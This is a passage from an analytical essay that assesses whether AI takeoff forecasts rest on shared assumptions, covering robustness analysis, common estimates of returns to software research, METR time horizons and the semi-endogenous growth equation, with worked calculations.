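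Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, raised a general objection to treating agreement between models as evidence. If scientists know that one of their models is true, then a result that follows from all of them must be true. But scientists usually know that every model is false somewhere, or do not know whether any is true. Agreement may then reflect only "something common among the frameworks". Orzack and Sober added that Levins's method rules out independence between the models because it requires them to share an assumption.

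They also argued that robust results are hard to test. When every model implies a result, data that favour one model over another cannot count for or against that result. Data on recent AI progress can help modellers choose between values of r, but if every takeoff model implied a short interval, choosing between the models would not test that result.

Kuorikoski and colleagues defended robustness analysis by arguing that only the models' *tractability assumptions* need to be independent, not the models as wholes. These are false assumptions that modellers make only so that they can do the mathematics, unlike the assumptions about the main causal mechanism, which they hope are true. If a result still holds when modellers swap one tractability assumption for another, it probably comes from the mechanism.

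Their main example is Paul Krugman's model of why industry clusters in one region. To avoid modelling a transport industry, Krugman assumed that part of every shipment melts away in transit, like an iceberg. Other economists replaced the melting with a cost that rises in a straight line, and also changed the description of consumers' tastes. In their models, industry still clustered when economies of scale were large and transport was cheap. This showed that the conclusion does not need the unrealistic melting assumption, only the realistic assumption that transport costs something.

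By this defence, if takeoff models that treat computing power and research skill differently all gave a short interval, that would be a reason to think their shared feedback loop produces a short interval when it works as the equations describe, but not that the real loop works that way. Kuorikoski and colleagues accept this limit, and write that robustness would be worthless if the assumptions about the mechanism had no empirical merit.

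Kuorikoski and colleagues accept that a hidden bias can also defeat the method. Many models of evolution agreed that natural selection between groups has no real effect. The philosopher William Wimsatt argued that they agreed because they all contained the same unstated assumption. Kuorikoski and colleagues count two tractability assumptions as independent if the modeller has no positive reason to expect the same error from both. By that standard, modellers can honestly treat their assumptions as independent even when those assumptions produce the same error.

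### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, thinks independence is the wrong thing to look for. Wimsatt had argued for independence on the grounds that if each of n independent methods misleads with probability p, all of them mislead with probability pⁿ. Schupbach replies that some of the best cases in the history of science do not fit this argument.

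In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains from one plant jiggling in water. He then saw the same motion with pollen from other plants, and later with powdered minerals. Physicists eventually took the motion as evidence for moving molecules in the liquid. The experiments were far from conditionally independent. If molecules were not the cause, some living force in pollen might have been, and then motion in one kind of pollen would have made motion in another kind much more likely.

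Schupbach argues that the experiments were still good evidence because each one ruled out a rival explanation. Tests on other pollens ruled out the idea that the first plant's unusual grains were responsible, and tests on minerals ruled out a living force. On his account, a new result adds support if the favoured hypothesis predicts it and a rival not yet ruled out predicts its absence. How much support it adds depends on how plausible the rival was and how well it fitted the earlier evidence.

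Suppose several takeoff models predict fast takeoff, and someone considers three possible explanations. They assign 40% to takeoff really being fast, 30% to the results coming from one suspect assumption about computing power, and 30% to some other flaw. A new model drops the suspect assumption and still predicts fast takeoff. This rules out the second explanation and raises the probability of fast takeoff from 40% to 40/70, or 57%. If the second explanation had started at only 5%, ruling it out would have raised the 40% to just 42%.

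The same reasoning shows how to raise the shared-flaw ceiling. Suppose the chance of a shared flaw is 20%, with 15 percentage points coming from one assumption and 5 from everything else. A model that avoids the assumption and still predicts fast takeoff reduces the chance of a remaining shared flaw to 5%. The ceiling on the likelihood ratio then rises from 5 to 20, and the highest probability that agreement can support rises from 56% to 83%. Adding a hundred more models that make the assumption would leave the ceiling at 5.

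Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, doubts that an account built on experiments carries over to models. Moving molecules can explain why minerals jiggle in water, but a future fast takeoff cannot explain why a model predicts one unless the model is also a good guide to takeoff. So the hypothesis under test has to be that takeoff will be fast and that all the models are adequate, not merely by luck. Harris argues that incompatible assumptions among the models are a problem for this combined hypothesis. Either the differences matter, and at most one of the models can be adequate, or they don't, and the models were bound to agree.

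Harris illustrates the two possibilities with a murder investigation. In Room A, exactly one person saw the crime, and the detective doesn't know who. As more people independently name the same suspect, the detective should grow more confident, because the witness is more likely to be among them. In Room B, either everyone saw the crime or nobody did, and they have all committed to the same answer. After hearing one of them, the detective learns nothing from the rest.

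Room A shows that agreement can be informative even when most of the sources are wrong about how things work, provided there is a witness in the room. For takeoff models, this means at least one must be adequate. Harris notes that this is hard to judge without knowing how well the set covers the plausible ways of modelling the subject, a problem that climate scientists have long faced too. If every takeoff modeller started from the same equation and it is wrong, there may be no adequate model in the set. *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) describes the value of robustness as evidence as contested.

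### Whether more varied evidence is always stronger

Hartmann and Bovens (2001) showed that, contrary to what most people would expect, two positive results from independent instruments are not always stronger evidence than two from the same instrument. They developed the argument further in a 2003 book. In their model, an instrument may be unreliable, in which case it gives its results at random.

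Two positive results from one instrument can be stronger evidence than one positive result from each of two instruments, as a simplified example shows. Suppose an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable. A reliable instrument is always right, and an unreliable one gives a positive result a quarter of the time, whatever the truth. One positive result has a likelihood ratio of 2. Positive results from two separate instruments have a ratio of 2 × 2, or 4. Two positive results from one instrument have a ratio of 5. An unreliable instrument would give two positives in a row only one time in sixteen, so the second positive makes it more likely that the instrument is reliable, which makes both results more credible.

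In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau (2013) showed that the usual expectation returns if unreliable sources are systematically biased instead of random. With the same numbers, suppose that each unreliable instrument is stuck on one result, and that a quarter of them are stuck on positive. Repeating a test on one instrument then leaves the ratio at 2, while two separate instruments still give 4. Claveau found a further difficulty when sources are only partly independent, as takeoff models are.

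Bovens and Hartmann were writing about instruments, and their exception depends on errors that vary between readings. A takeoff model with a wrong equation, by contrast, gives the same wrong answer on every run, so ten thousand simulations from one model cannot replace a second model that starts from a different equation.

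## Shared estimates of the returns to software research

Forethought, Chan and colleagues, and Tadepalli all have to infer r, the returns to software research, from the history of AI research. Very little of that history is usable, and most published values of r are based on the same few measurements. An error in one of those measurements would affect several models.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

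The basic method comes from economists who wanted to know whether ideas were getting harder to find. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the growth of research effort in several industries with the growth of what the research produced. When both grow at steady rates, r is the ratio between them:

r = λ/β = growth rate of technology / growth rate of research effort

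Doubling the density of a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, which is growth of roughly 7% a year over about four decades. Density grew roughly 35% a year, doubling about every two years, so r was about 5. Each doubling of research input therefore produced about five doublings of density, even though each researcher achieved far less than before. For the whole US economy, the same method gives an r of only about 0.32.

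Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this method naive and its results rough estimates. Better statistics would only partly help, because the two growth rates have to describe the same activity. Bloom and colleagues gave up on several cases for this reason. For example, they had a good record of the falling price of light, but the fall came from better generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they did not know how to add up all the research behind those inventions. AI software poses the same difficulty because it draws on work at companies, in universities and in neighbouring fields.

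### Epoch AI's measurements

Researchers at Epoch AI produced the two rates of software progress that later estimates of r use most. In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found that the computing power needed to reach a given accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, halved about every 9 months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues did a similar analysis of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found a halving time of 8.4 months, with an interval from 4.5 to 14.3. Tadepalli converts these to continuous growth rates of 0.92 and 0.99 a year, where 0.69 means one doubling a year.

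These rates supply only the numerator of r. Erdil and colleagues then estimated r itself, and their best data came from computer chess. The developers of Stockfish, a free and very strong chess program, estimate the gain in playing strength each time they add an improvement. Epoch's researchers converted those gains into equivalent computing time, which gave them a detailed record of efficiency from 2013 to 2024, including a jump in 2020 when Stockfish adopted neural networks. They measured research input by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. The resulting r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

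The researchers had much less data for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. For each, they had only an average rate of progress and a count of the authors publishing in the field. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarises the work, describes the method as a Bayesian update on one data point. The researchers started from a vague prior over λ and β and adjusted it to fit that growth rate. All four median estimates were above 1, but none significantly so. Epoch AI gave more weight to the chess result and concluded that the data were not strong evidence for a software singularity.

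One data point cannot determine both exponents, λ and β, because many pairs of values give the same ratio. The data mostly constrain that ratio, so the separate estimates of λ and β depend largely on the prior. Calculating how long an acceleration takes requires both exponents.

### Who measured and who inherited

Forethought's two papers contain no new measurements of software progress. Tadepalli, who compares the published estimates, reports that Eth and Davidson compared doubling times from several fields with the growth of research input. They gave a range of 1 to 4 for r, the returns to software research, with no central value. Davidson and Houlden based their range for r on computer vision.

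Ho and Whitfill gathered new data only for the denominator of the fraction. They counted papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language modelling using OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. For the numerator, they used existing estimates of software progress, and they fitted the equation with the Bayesian method of Erdil and colleagues. Language modelling, which the 2024 work had not covered, had the highest estimated r of the three fields.

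Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three fields and collected no data on r themselves. They describe the research input as the number of unique authors, which matches Epoch's 2024 work, but Ho and Whitfill describe it as a count of papers.

Tadepalli combined four earlier measurements of efficiency and divided the result by staff growth at leading AI companies, about 0.86 a year. The staff figure comes partly from Ho and Whitfill's data on OpenAI and partly from Epoch AI's headcounts. The table shows the r that each efficiency measurement would give on its own.

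| Measure of efficiency | Growth a year | r on its own | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed to run a model at a fixed test score | 1.17 | 1.36 | 1/2 |
| Computing power needed to train language models | 0.99 | 1.15 | 1/6 |
| Computing power needed to train image classifiers | 0.92 | 1.07 | 1/6 |
| Training gains that do not depend on scale | 0.09 | 0.10 | 1/6 |
| Weighted average | 0.92 | 1.07 | |

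The second and third rows come from the two Epoch studies. The first and last come from two 2025 papers by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, so half of the weight goes to the price of running models and a third to the older Epoch rates.

The published estimates together look like this:

| Estimate | Central r | Range | Source of the rate of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | New: Stockfish's records |
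| Eth and Davidson, several fields | None | 1–4 | Inherited |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Inherited: computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Inherited |
| Ho and Whitfill, reinforcement learning | About 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 | Inherited |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Inherited |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Inherited: the four measurements above |

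Five of the seven ranges contain 1 well inside their bounds, and Eth and Davidson's starts at 1. Only the language-model range is entirely above 1, and only slightly. The ranges also differ in kind. Ho and Whitfill's are 90% credible intervals, the chess and Tadepalli ranges are 95% intervals, and Davidson and Houlden chose theirs as an input to their simulations.

Five of the six central estimates are above 1, which favours acceleration, but they are not five independent findings. Computer vision alone is used in three of them: Davidson and Houlden's, one of Ho and Whitfill's, and Tadepalli's, where it makes up a sixth of the estimate.

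If software really progressed a quarter more slowly than Epoch's two training studies found, which is well within both studies' intervals, three of the four estimates would fall below the threshold of 1, reversing their central finding. With the ratio method, the computer-vision estimate would fall from 1.26 to about 0.95, and Davidson and Houlden's median from 1.2 to 0.9. Tadepalli's would fall less, from 1.07 to about 0.98, because two-thirds of its weight comes from other measurements. The language-model estimate would stay above 1, at about 1.4.

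### Counting researchers

Every estimate of r needs a measure of research effort, and all the available measures are incomplete. Counting papers misses the people who train models at companies and publish little, and counting staff at OpenAI misses the academics whose ideas OpenAI uses. A count of papers on language processing also misses research borrowed from other fields. The Transformer, the design behind current language models, relies on residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision.

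The effect on the estimate of r depends on whether the missing research grew faster or slower than the counted research. Ho and Whitfill think university research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, in both people and computing power. If so, including it would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r. Erdil and colleagues make the related point that narrow measures of a new field start from a lower base, so they often grow much faster than broad ones.

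The choice of input measure can matter more than everything else in the calculation. Tadepalli divides an efficiency growth rate of 0.92 by staff growth at the leading companies and gets an r of 1.07. He also reports that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by about 23% a year. Dividing the same efficiency growth rate by that figure would give an r of about 4.4. A third measure, which counts both staff and the computing power used for experiments, grows at 1.15 a year and would give an r of 0.8.

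Erdil and colleagues tested which measure of research effort best explains past progress and found that often none fits the data significantly better than an equation in which effort has no effect. They conclude that the choice of measure frequently has to rest on prior judgement.

### Assuming steady progress

Most of the efficiency studies give one average growth rate for a period of years, so Ho and Whitfill assume that software improved at a constant rate. They consider the evidence for this assumption quite weak.

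In the growth equation, progress speeds up when λ times the growth rate of research effort is larger than β times the growth rate of technology. λ/β is then larger than technology's growth rate divided by research effort's, so the simple method, which assumes a constant rate of progress, underestimates r. It overestimates r when progress is slowing down. Ho and Whitfill suggest that the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped progress up. If so, estimates that assume a constant rate are too low.

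The fraction's numerator and denominator also often cover different years. Tadepalli's data on staff growth come largely from after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, while the training studies go back to 2012 and the data on running costs cover only April 2024 to November 2025. If AI companies' staff grew more slowly before ChatGPT than after it, dividing the older rates of progress by recent staff growth makes r too low.

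### Training efficiency and running efficiency

*Inference* efficiency, or how much compute it takes to run a model, is what matters for the feedback loop, but most estimates of r use the compute needed to train one. The reinforcement-learning figure in Epoch AI's 2024 work instead measures how much experience a system needs to learn. Epoch AI warns that for measures like these, an r of 1 does not always mark the point where progress would start to accelerate.

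Chan and colleagues say it is unknown how similar the returns are under the two measures. The one direct comparison is mildly reassuring. Gundlach and colleagues found that, for openly released models, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a graduate-level science test by a factor of 3.22 a year. That is slightly faster than the rate in the training studies, and combined with Tadepalli's figure for staff growth it would give an r of 1.36. But their 90% interval runs from 1.54 to 6.75, which corresponds to an r between 0.5 and 2.2.

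Some of the reduction in the computing power needed to run models may also come from using more computing power in training. Developers can make a small model more capable by training it for longer or on the output of a larger one, which saves computing power every time they run it. A company with a fixed stock of chips could not keep making that trade, so this effect would push an estimate based on the computing power needed to run models too high.

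### Growth in computing power

Every estimate covers a period when computing power grew very quickly, and this is the flaw most likely to make takeoff look faster than it would be. Some of the progress that researchers attribute to better software may have needed the larger computers. Most models of a software explosion hold hardware fixed. Under that condition, this part of the progress would shrink or disappear, and r would be lower than the historical figure.

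In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by retraining older designs with and without individual innovations and extrapolating the differences to the largest models. Tadepalli reports that they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit grows with scale, such as the move to the Transformer, contributed 2,700-fold. Dividing that out leaves a gain of about 2.6-fold in eleven years, or growth of 0.09 a year, and an r of about 0.1.

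That is probably too pessimistic for a software explosion. A company with a very large but fixed stock of chips would still benefit from new ideas that work only at large scale, because it already operates at that scale. But it would lose the extra benefit that old ideas gain as computing power grows. The right figure therefore lies somewhere between the language-model study's 0.09 and 0.99, and nobody has established where.

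Finding new ideas may also take a lot of computing power. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes research at the University of Chicago's XLab, which found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale were roughly the ones that needed the most computing power to discover and check. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates, and suggests that better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms.

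Tadepalli's estimate of r depends heavily on the weight he gives the low figure. Without it, and with the other three measurements kept in proportion, r would be about 1.26. Giving it a weight of one-sixth (about 17%) lowers r to 1.07, and a weight of about 23% would lower it to 1. He finds that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24%.

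Some omissions would instead make the published estimates of r too low. Most estimates cover only the first and largest stage of training, and Chan and colleagues point out that this leaves out improvements from later training and from the tools around a model. Measuring progress by the size of the workforce would also understate it if a more capable AI is worth more than any number of mediocre ones. Since there are errors in both directions, the true r could easily be above or below 1. But estimating r for another field of AI would not reveal the error caused by the growth of computing power, because that growth affected every field in the same years.

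### From r to a year and a half

Chan and colleagues calculate that a tenfold speed-up would take 17 months, assuming that λ is 1.40, β is 1.01 and software efficiency doubles nine times, with the first doubling taking 4.5 months. If λ is 30% lower, at 0.98, and the other assumptions stay the same, r falls from 1.39 to about 0.97 and each doubling takes about 2% longer than the last. Nine doublings then take 44 months, after which progress is about 17% slower than at the start, and the tenfold speed-up never happens. An r of 0.97 is well inside the 90% intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning, so the data for those two fields cannot rule this case out.

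Ho and Whitfill, like Ord, consider an exponent λ above 1 unrealistic. They say the data are too limited to estimate the individual exponents well, but hope the ratio is more reliable. The 17-month figure depends on the difference between the exponents as well as their ratio, so it relies on the individual estimates, which they trust less.

If r stays at 1.39 but λ is 1, the usual upper limit, β is about 0.72 and the difference is 0.28. Progress then takes about 23 months to become ten times as fast. With the same r and λ at 0.5, it takes about 44 months.

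The starting pace, a doubling every 4.5 months, comes from a separate 2025 paper by Ho and others that compares AI models across many benchmarks. In another calculation, Ho and Whitfill put the growth of language-model efficiency at about threefold a year, or a doubling every seven and a half months. With that slower pace and Chan and colleagues' exponents, the 17 months becomes about 29. The 17-month calculation combines a new estimate of the pace with an r based on older data. A faster recent pace might itself be a reason to revise r upward, if the growth of research effort has not sped up as much.

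The next table shows the same calculation for the other published values of r, with λ = 1 and a first doubling time of 4.5 months.

| r | Where the value comes from | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.89 | Ho and Whitfill, language models | About 15 months |
| 1.39 | Chan and colleagues, average of three fields | About 23 months |
| 1.26 | Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | About 30 months |
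| 1.2 | Davidson and Houlden's median | About 37 months |
| 1.07 | Tadepalli | About 7.6 years |
| 0.83 | Erdil and colleagues, computer chess | Never |

Most of the central estimates are between 1 and 1.9, but the corresponding times range from just over a year to never. The value of 1.07 is also the lower end of the 90% interval for language models, so even the most favourable field is compatible with an acceleration that takes most of a decade, if λ is at most 1. The table assumes that progress starts at its recent pace, without the initial speed-up from automation that Forethought's simulations include.

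### Estimates from other data

A few calculations rely less on these shared measurements. One is Ho and Whitfill's second estimate for language models, which replaces paper counts with data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Its spending on computing power grew at about 1.3 a year and its staff at about 0.85. They weight these by their shares of research spending, roughly two-thirds and one-third, and divide them into a rate of software progress of 1.1:

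r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is about half the 1.89 they obtained for language models from paper counts. Dividing by staff growth alone would give 1.29, but that would credit the staff with progress that the extra computing power helped produce. The research input here is new, but the rate of software progress still comes from studies of training efficiency in language models, so any error in those studies would carry over to this estimate.

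The estimate from running costs is independent in its measure of software progress but not in its measure of research input. Gundlach and colleagues measured progress from the prices of openly released models, which are unrelated to the training studies. Tadepalli then divides by the same sort of staff counts that Ho and Whitfill used, so an error in those counts would affect both estimates. The reinforcement learning estimate also has its own measure of progress, but Ho and Whitfill measured its research input in the same way as for their other two fields.

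Chess is the only case with separate data for both halves. It also has the most detailed record and gives the lowest r for any kind of software. But a chess engine is a single program with one clear measure of success, so lessons from improving it may not carry over to language models. The input is the number of tests, so the estimate describes returns to experiments more than returns to researchers. Epoch AI treats the result as weak evidence against an explosion, which seems fair.

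The estimates of r that rely least on the shared data fall on both sides of 1: 0.83 for chess, 0.96 for OpenAI and 1.36 for running costs. Like the other software estimates, all three are far higher than the 0.32 for the US economy. But they don't independently support the claim that r is above 1, which a software explosion depends on.

### METR's time horizons

METR's measurements of *time horizon* are the other widely shared source of data. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a set probability, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The AI Futures Project uses the trend in time horizons to forecast when its Automated Coder will arrive. Chan and colleagues use it to suggest that AI could complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028.

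Tadepalli relies on it most. He needs to know how quickly AI is taking over research tasks, but no one has published a list of those tasks, so he combines the growth of the time horizon with the distribution of task lengths in METR's own test suite. If AI can do another batch of tasks each time the horizon doubles, he can use the two to estimate how fast the share left to humans is shrinking. With his central values, each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work.

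Users of the same data have chosen different rates. Tadepalli uses a doubling time of 131 days, based on the period since 2023, while Chan and colleagues use about three months, based on the period since 2024. The doubling time for 2019 to 2025 is 196 days. These rates differ only because the trend lines start in different years, though a reader might think the forecasts rest on different evidence.

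The tasks also differ from ordinary research. METR notes that they have automatic scoring, a clear scope and little outside context, which probably makes them easier for AI than a typical project of the same length. Few of the tasks are long. METR's suite lists 31 tasks at eight hours or more, but only five of those lengths were measured by timing people, and the longest timed task took 18.5 hours. Tadepalli's central value for the distribution of long tasks is based on the 15 timed tasks that took more than four hours.

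His conclusion would still hold if the trend were off by a large amount. It requires capability returns, his measure of whether AI takes over tasks fast enough, to exceed 1, and at the central values they are 3.45. A change in the time horizon trend alone would reduce them to 1 only if the horizon doubled about every 15 months instead of every 131 days. Mistakes in how he uses the data could more easily reduce them that far. Returns drop to about 1.4 if long tasks make up as much of the work as the least favourable fit implies, and to about 0.9 if software also deserves only the smallest share of credit in his range.

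In the forecasts by the AI Futures Project and by Chan and colleagues, the time horizon mainly affects the predicted date of automation. If METR's tasks exaggerate what AI can do in real research, these forecasts would all put the start of takeoff too early, but the error would affect the predicted length of takeoff much less.

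## A common equation for research progress

An estimate of r describes past research. To get a takeoff interval from it, a modeller also needs a rule for how progress responds when research effort grows far faster than it ever has. Nearly every takeoff modeller uses the semi-endogenous growth equation or a close variant, so its failure at such growth rates would affect almost all of their results.

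### Which models use it

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and *GATE* both use a semi-endogenous growth model to convert research inputs into software efficiency, according to the AI Futures Project. Forethought's two papers on a software explosion do much the same. Chan and colleagues use the simplest form of this model, without bottlenecks from computing power or data.

Other modellers extend the equation. Tadepalli models the returns to efficiency and capability separately. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek link several research sectors, so that progress in one makes research in the others more productive. In their model, higher economic output also funds more research.

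*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) also starts from Jones's model but lets its exponents change as technology advances, so an acceleration can begin and later stop. In the paper's rough calibration, progress sustains its own acceleration only if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities makes AI research at least 15% more productive. The paper estimates that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and that it has been rising.

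The main exception is the AI 2027 takeoff forecast, which relies mostly on its team's judgements.

Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, has used the equation in much of his own work. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, he worries that people who forecast the effects of AI may have anchored on it too much, partly by accident. Its main proponent, Jones, has long been interested in AI, and several of the researchers involved, including Davidson and Trammell, happen to find the equation compelling.

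### What the equation settles before any data enter

After full automation, the growth rate of A is c·A^(λ−β). Because λ and β are constants, if the second doubling of A is faster than the first, each later doubling is faster than the one before it.

Acceleration of this kind always ends in infinity at a finite date. If the first doubling takes a time T, the date follows from

time to infinity = T / (1 − 2^−(λ−β))

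This gives the 19-month limit in Chan and colleagues' worked example. If λ−β were only 0.01, each doubling would take 99.3% as long as the one before, and A would still reach infinity after about 54 years. Any values of λ and β that keep making each doubling shorter than the last also make A reach infinity in a finite time.

The equation also explains why an explosion in Tadepalli's model needs efficiency gains, however capable AI becomes. Those gains work like population growth, because they increase the number of AI researchers. Without them that number stays fixed, and in a semi-endogenous model a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain even exponential growth. This conclusion comes from growth theory, and nobody has observed it in AI research.

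Some growth theorists would reject this equation. Trammell describes a rival school, *second-wave endogenous*, in which a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing exponentially. When the population rises, firms develop a wider range of products, so the number of researchers working on each product stays the same and growth does not speed up. Bloom and colleagues found that individual products need ever more research to keep improving. This seems to count against the second-wave view, but inventors may leave a product once it gets hard to improve and start on a new one.

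Trammell thinks researchers' productivity has fallen mostly because ideas have become harder to find. If the rival school is right, the range of possible outcomes after automation is wider in both directions. One version of its theory allows very fast growth that never reaches infinity. In another, which he finds much less plausible, well-coordinated AI researchers could produce an explosion without becoming more numerous or more intelligent than human researchers.

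Ord points out that a model in which A stands for efficiency describes an explosion of labour, not intelligence. This could make the results too cautious, because AI could also work on its own intelligence. But even unlimited efficiency might not produce superintelligence. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check, and AI might stop improving at tasks without such answers.

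### Acceleration without a singularity

Mathematicians call the point where a curve reaches infinity a *singularity*. Ord asks how far the singularities in takeoff models depend on the choice of a power law, meaning a rule in which the rate of progress is proportional to A raised to a fixed power. He replaces the power law with a general rule, dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives the time to infinity:

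t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

A singularity occurs only if this total is finite. For a power law it is finite whenever the exponent is above 1, even at 1.001. For the rule f(A) = A·log(A) it is infinite, although the growth rate, log(A), keeps rising as A rises. The solution to that rule is

A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

which is *double-exponential* growth. Starting from 2, A reaches about 7 after one unit of time, 170 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 million billion after four. It outgrows every exponential curve and is still finite at every date.

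| Rate of progress, f(A) | Growth of A | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| √A | Like t² | No |
| A | Exponential | No |
| A·log(A) | Double exponential | No |
| A·log(A)² | Faster than any hyperbola | Yes |
| A^1.001 | Hyperbolic | Yes |
| A² | Hyperbolic | Yes |

The rule A·log(A) could describe AI research if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of A, perhaps because they learn a little from one another. Ord regards this as a narrow case, since crowding or ideas getting harder to find could easily cancel the effect. He would give it little attention if real feedback loops did not take time.

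### Feedback loops that take time

In a continuous equation, each improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, a company has to develop and train an AI system before that system can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the *generation time*. It can be seconds for changes to the software around a model, months for better training methods, and decades for a new generation of chipmaking machines.

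He therefore replaces the continuous equation with steps, in which each loop adds f(A) to A. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, A is 2 after one loop, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and more than 3 million after the fifth. Under the continuous equation, A reaches infinity in the time the first loop takes.

If every loop takes the same time, no choice of f can produce a singularity, because only a finite number of loops fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if loops get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

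A singularity requires infinitely many loops in a finite time, so the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough to keep the total finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition. Suppose the first loop takes six months. If each loop takes half as long as the last, all of them fit into one year. If each loop instead takes six months divided by its number (6, 3, 2, 1.5 months and so on), the total time grows without limit and there is no singularity. Even so, a million loops would fit into about seven years.

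The size of the improvements matters much less. Ord proves that when the Zeno condition holds, a singularity occurs as long as A grows without bound, even if each loop adds only 1 to A. When the condition fails, even very large improvements cannot produce a singularity.

Doubling times, which modellers usually track, do not show whether the condition holds. If each loop multiplies A by a larger factor than the previous one did, the doubling time shrinks towards zero even though every loop still takes six months.

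### How much this slows takeoff

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. He considers it plausible that growth would accelerate while automation shortened generation times, settle into a much faster exponential once they could get no shorter, and level off as AI approached some limit on its abilities.

That changes the shape of takeoff more than its length. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, nine doublings take 17 months. If the doublings instead shorten in the same way until one takes two months, and then stay at that length, there is no singularity, but the nine doublings still take only about 23 months. Ord himself warns that even a tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would bring a decade of progress every year.

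His result is a bigger problem for the use of historical data. Under a power law, a value of r measured over one period determines growth at every later stage. Under a general rule, no measurement over a limited period can show whether growth will reach a singularity. If AI capability grew 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, a modeller using a power law would infer hyperbolic growth. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would never reach infinity. Ord would still count a measured acceleration as limited evidence for an explosion.

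### Limits to parallel research

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects to how the equation treats very large numbers of researchers. In the equation, doubling research effort always multiplies the pace of progress by the same factor, 2^λ, whether there are a thousand researchers or a trillion. So even if λ is low, a company with enough researchers could progress at any speed.

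Trammell considers this implausible. Even an unlimited number of today's engineers could not double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. AI research has similar delays. Parts of a training run have to wait for earlier parts to finish, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid duplicating work and learn from one another's results.

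Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at any one time. The ceiling depends on *parallelization technology*, the tools and methods for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. Anthropic's agent teams, for example, let one project use more AI agents at once. AIs doing research can share code and experiment records without years of training, so he expects automation to raise the ceiling sharply, but only once.

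The outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it keeps up with the supply of research effort, the standard result holds. If it lags somewhat behind, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough for exponential growth, automation speeds up progress but does not make it accelerate indefinitely.

If, as a simplification, the ceiling limits research from the start and rises in proportion to A^φ (phi), the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λφ−β). Progress then accelerates only if φ is greater than β/λ, which equals 1/r. With Chan and colleagues' exponents and starting pace, nine doublings take 17 months if φ is 1, about 26 months if φ is 0.85, and about 40 months if φ is 0.72, where acceleration disappears. With Tadepalli's r of 1.07, acceleration disappears once φ falls to 0.93, because a smaller lag is enough to prevent an explosion when r is closer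 to 1.

Past data may not reveal the ceiling. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than any difficulty in using them in parallel. If so, modellers could estimate r correctly from history and still get takeoff wrong, and they would all err by predicting one that is too fast. A historical r below 1 would still rule out an explosion with fixed inputs, but an r above 1 would no longer be enough to predict one.

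Trammell nevertheless thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, and he is mainly unsure when. Hardly anyone has studied how many AI agents can work on a problem before extra agents mostly duplicate work. He proposes testing this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that economists have checked models of this kind against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion. They report that the number of US researchers took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. If software efficiency doubled every 4.5 months after full automation, the number of automated researchers would grow a hundredfold in two and a half years.

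*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar extrapolation for technology as a whole. It argues that global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as that done by people. It concludes that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in under a decade. Trammell's ceiling applies here too, because the argument depends on putting a huge increase in research effort to use.

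### Research taste

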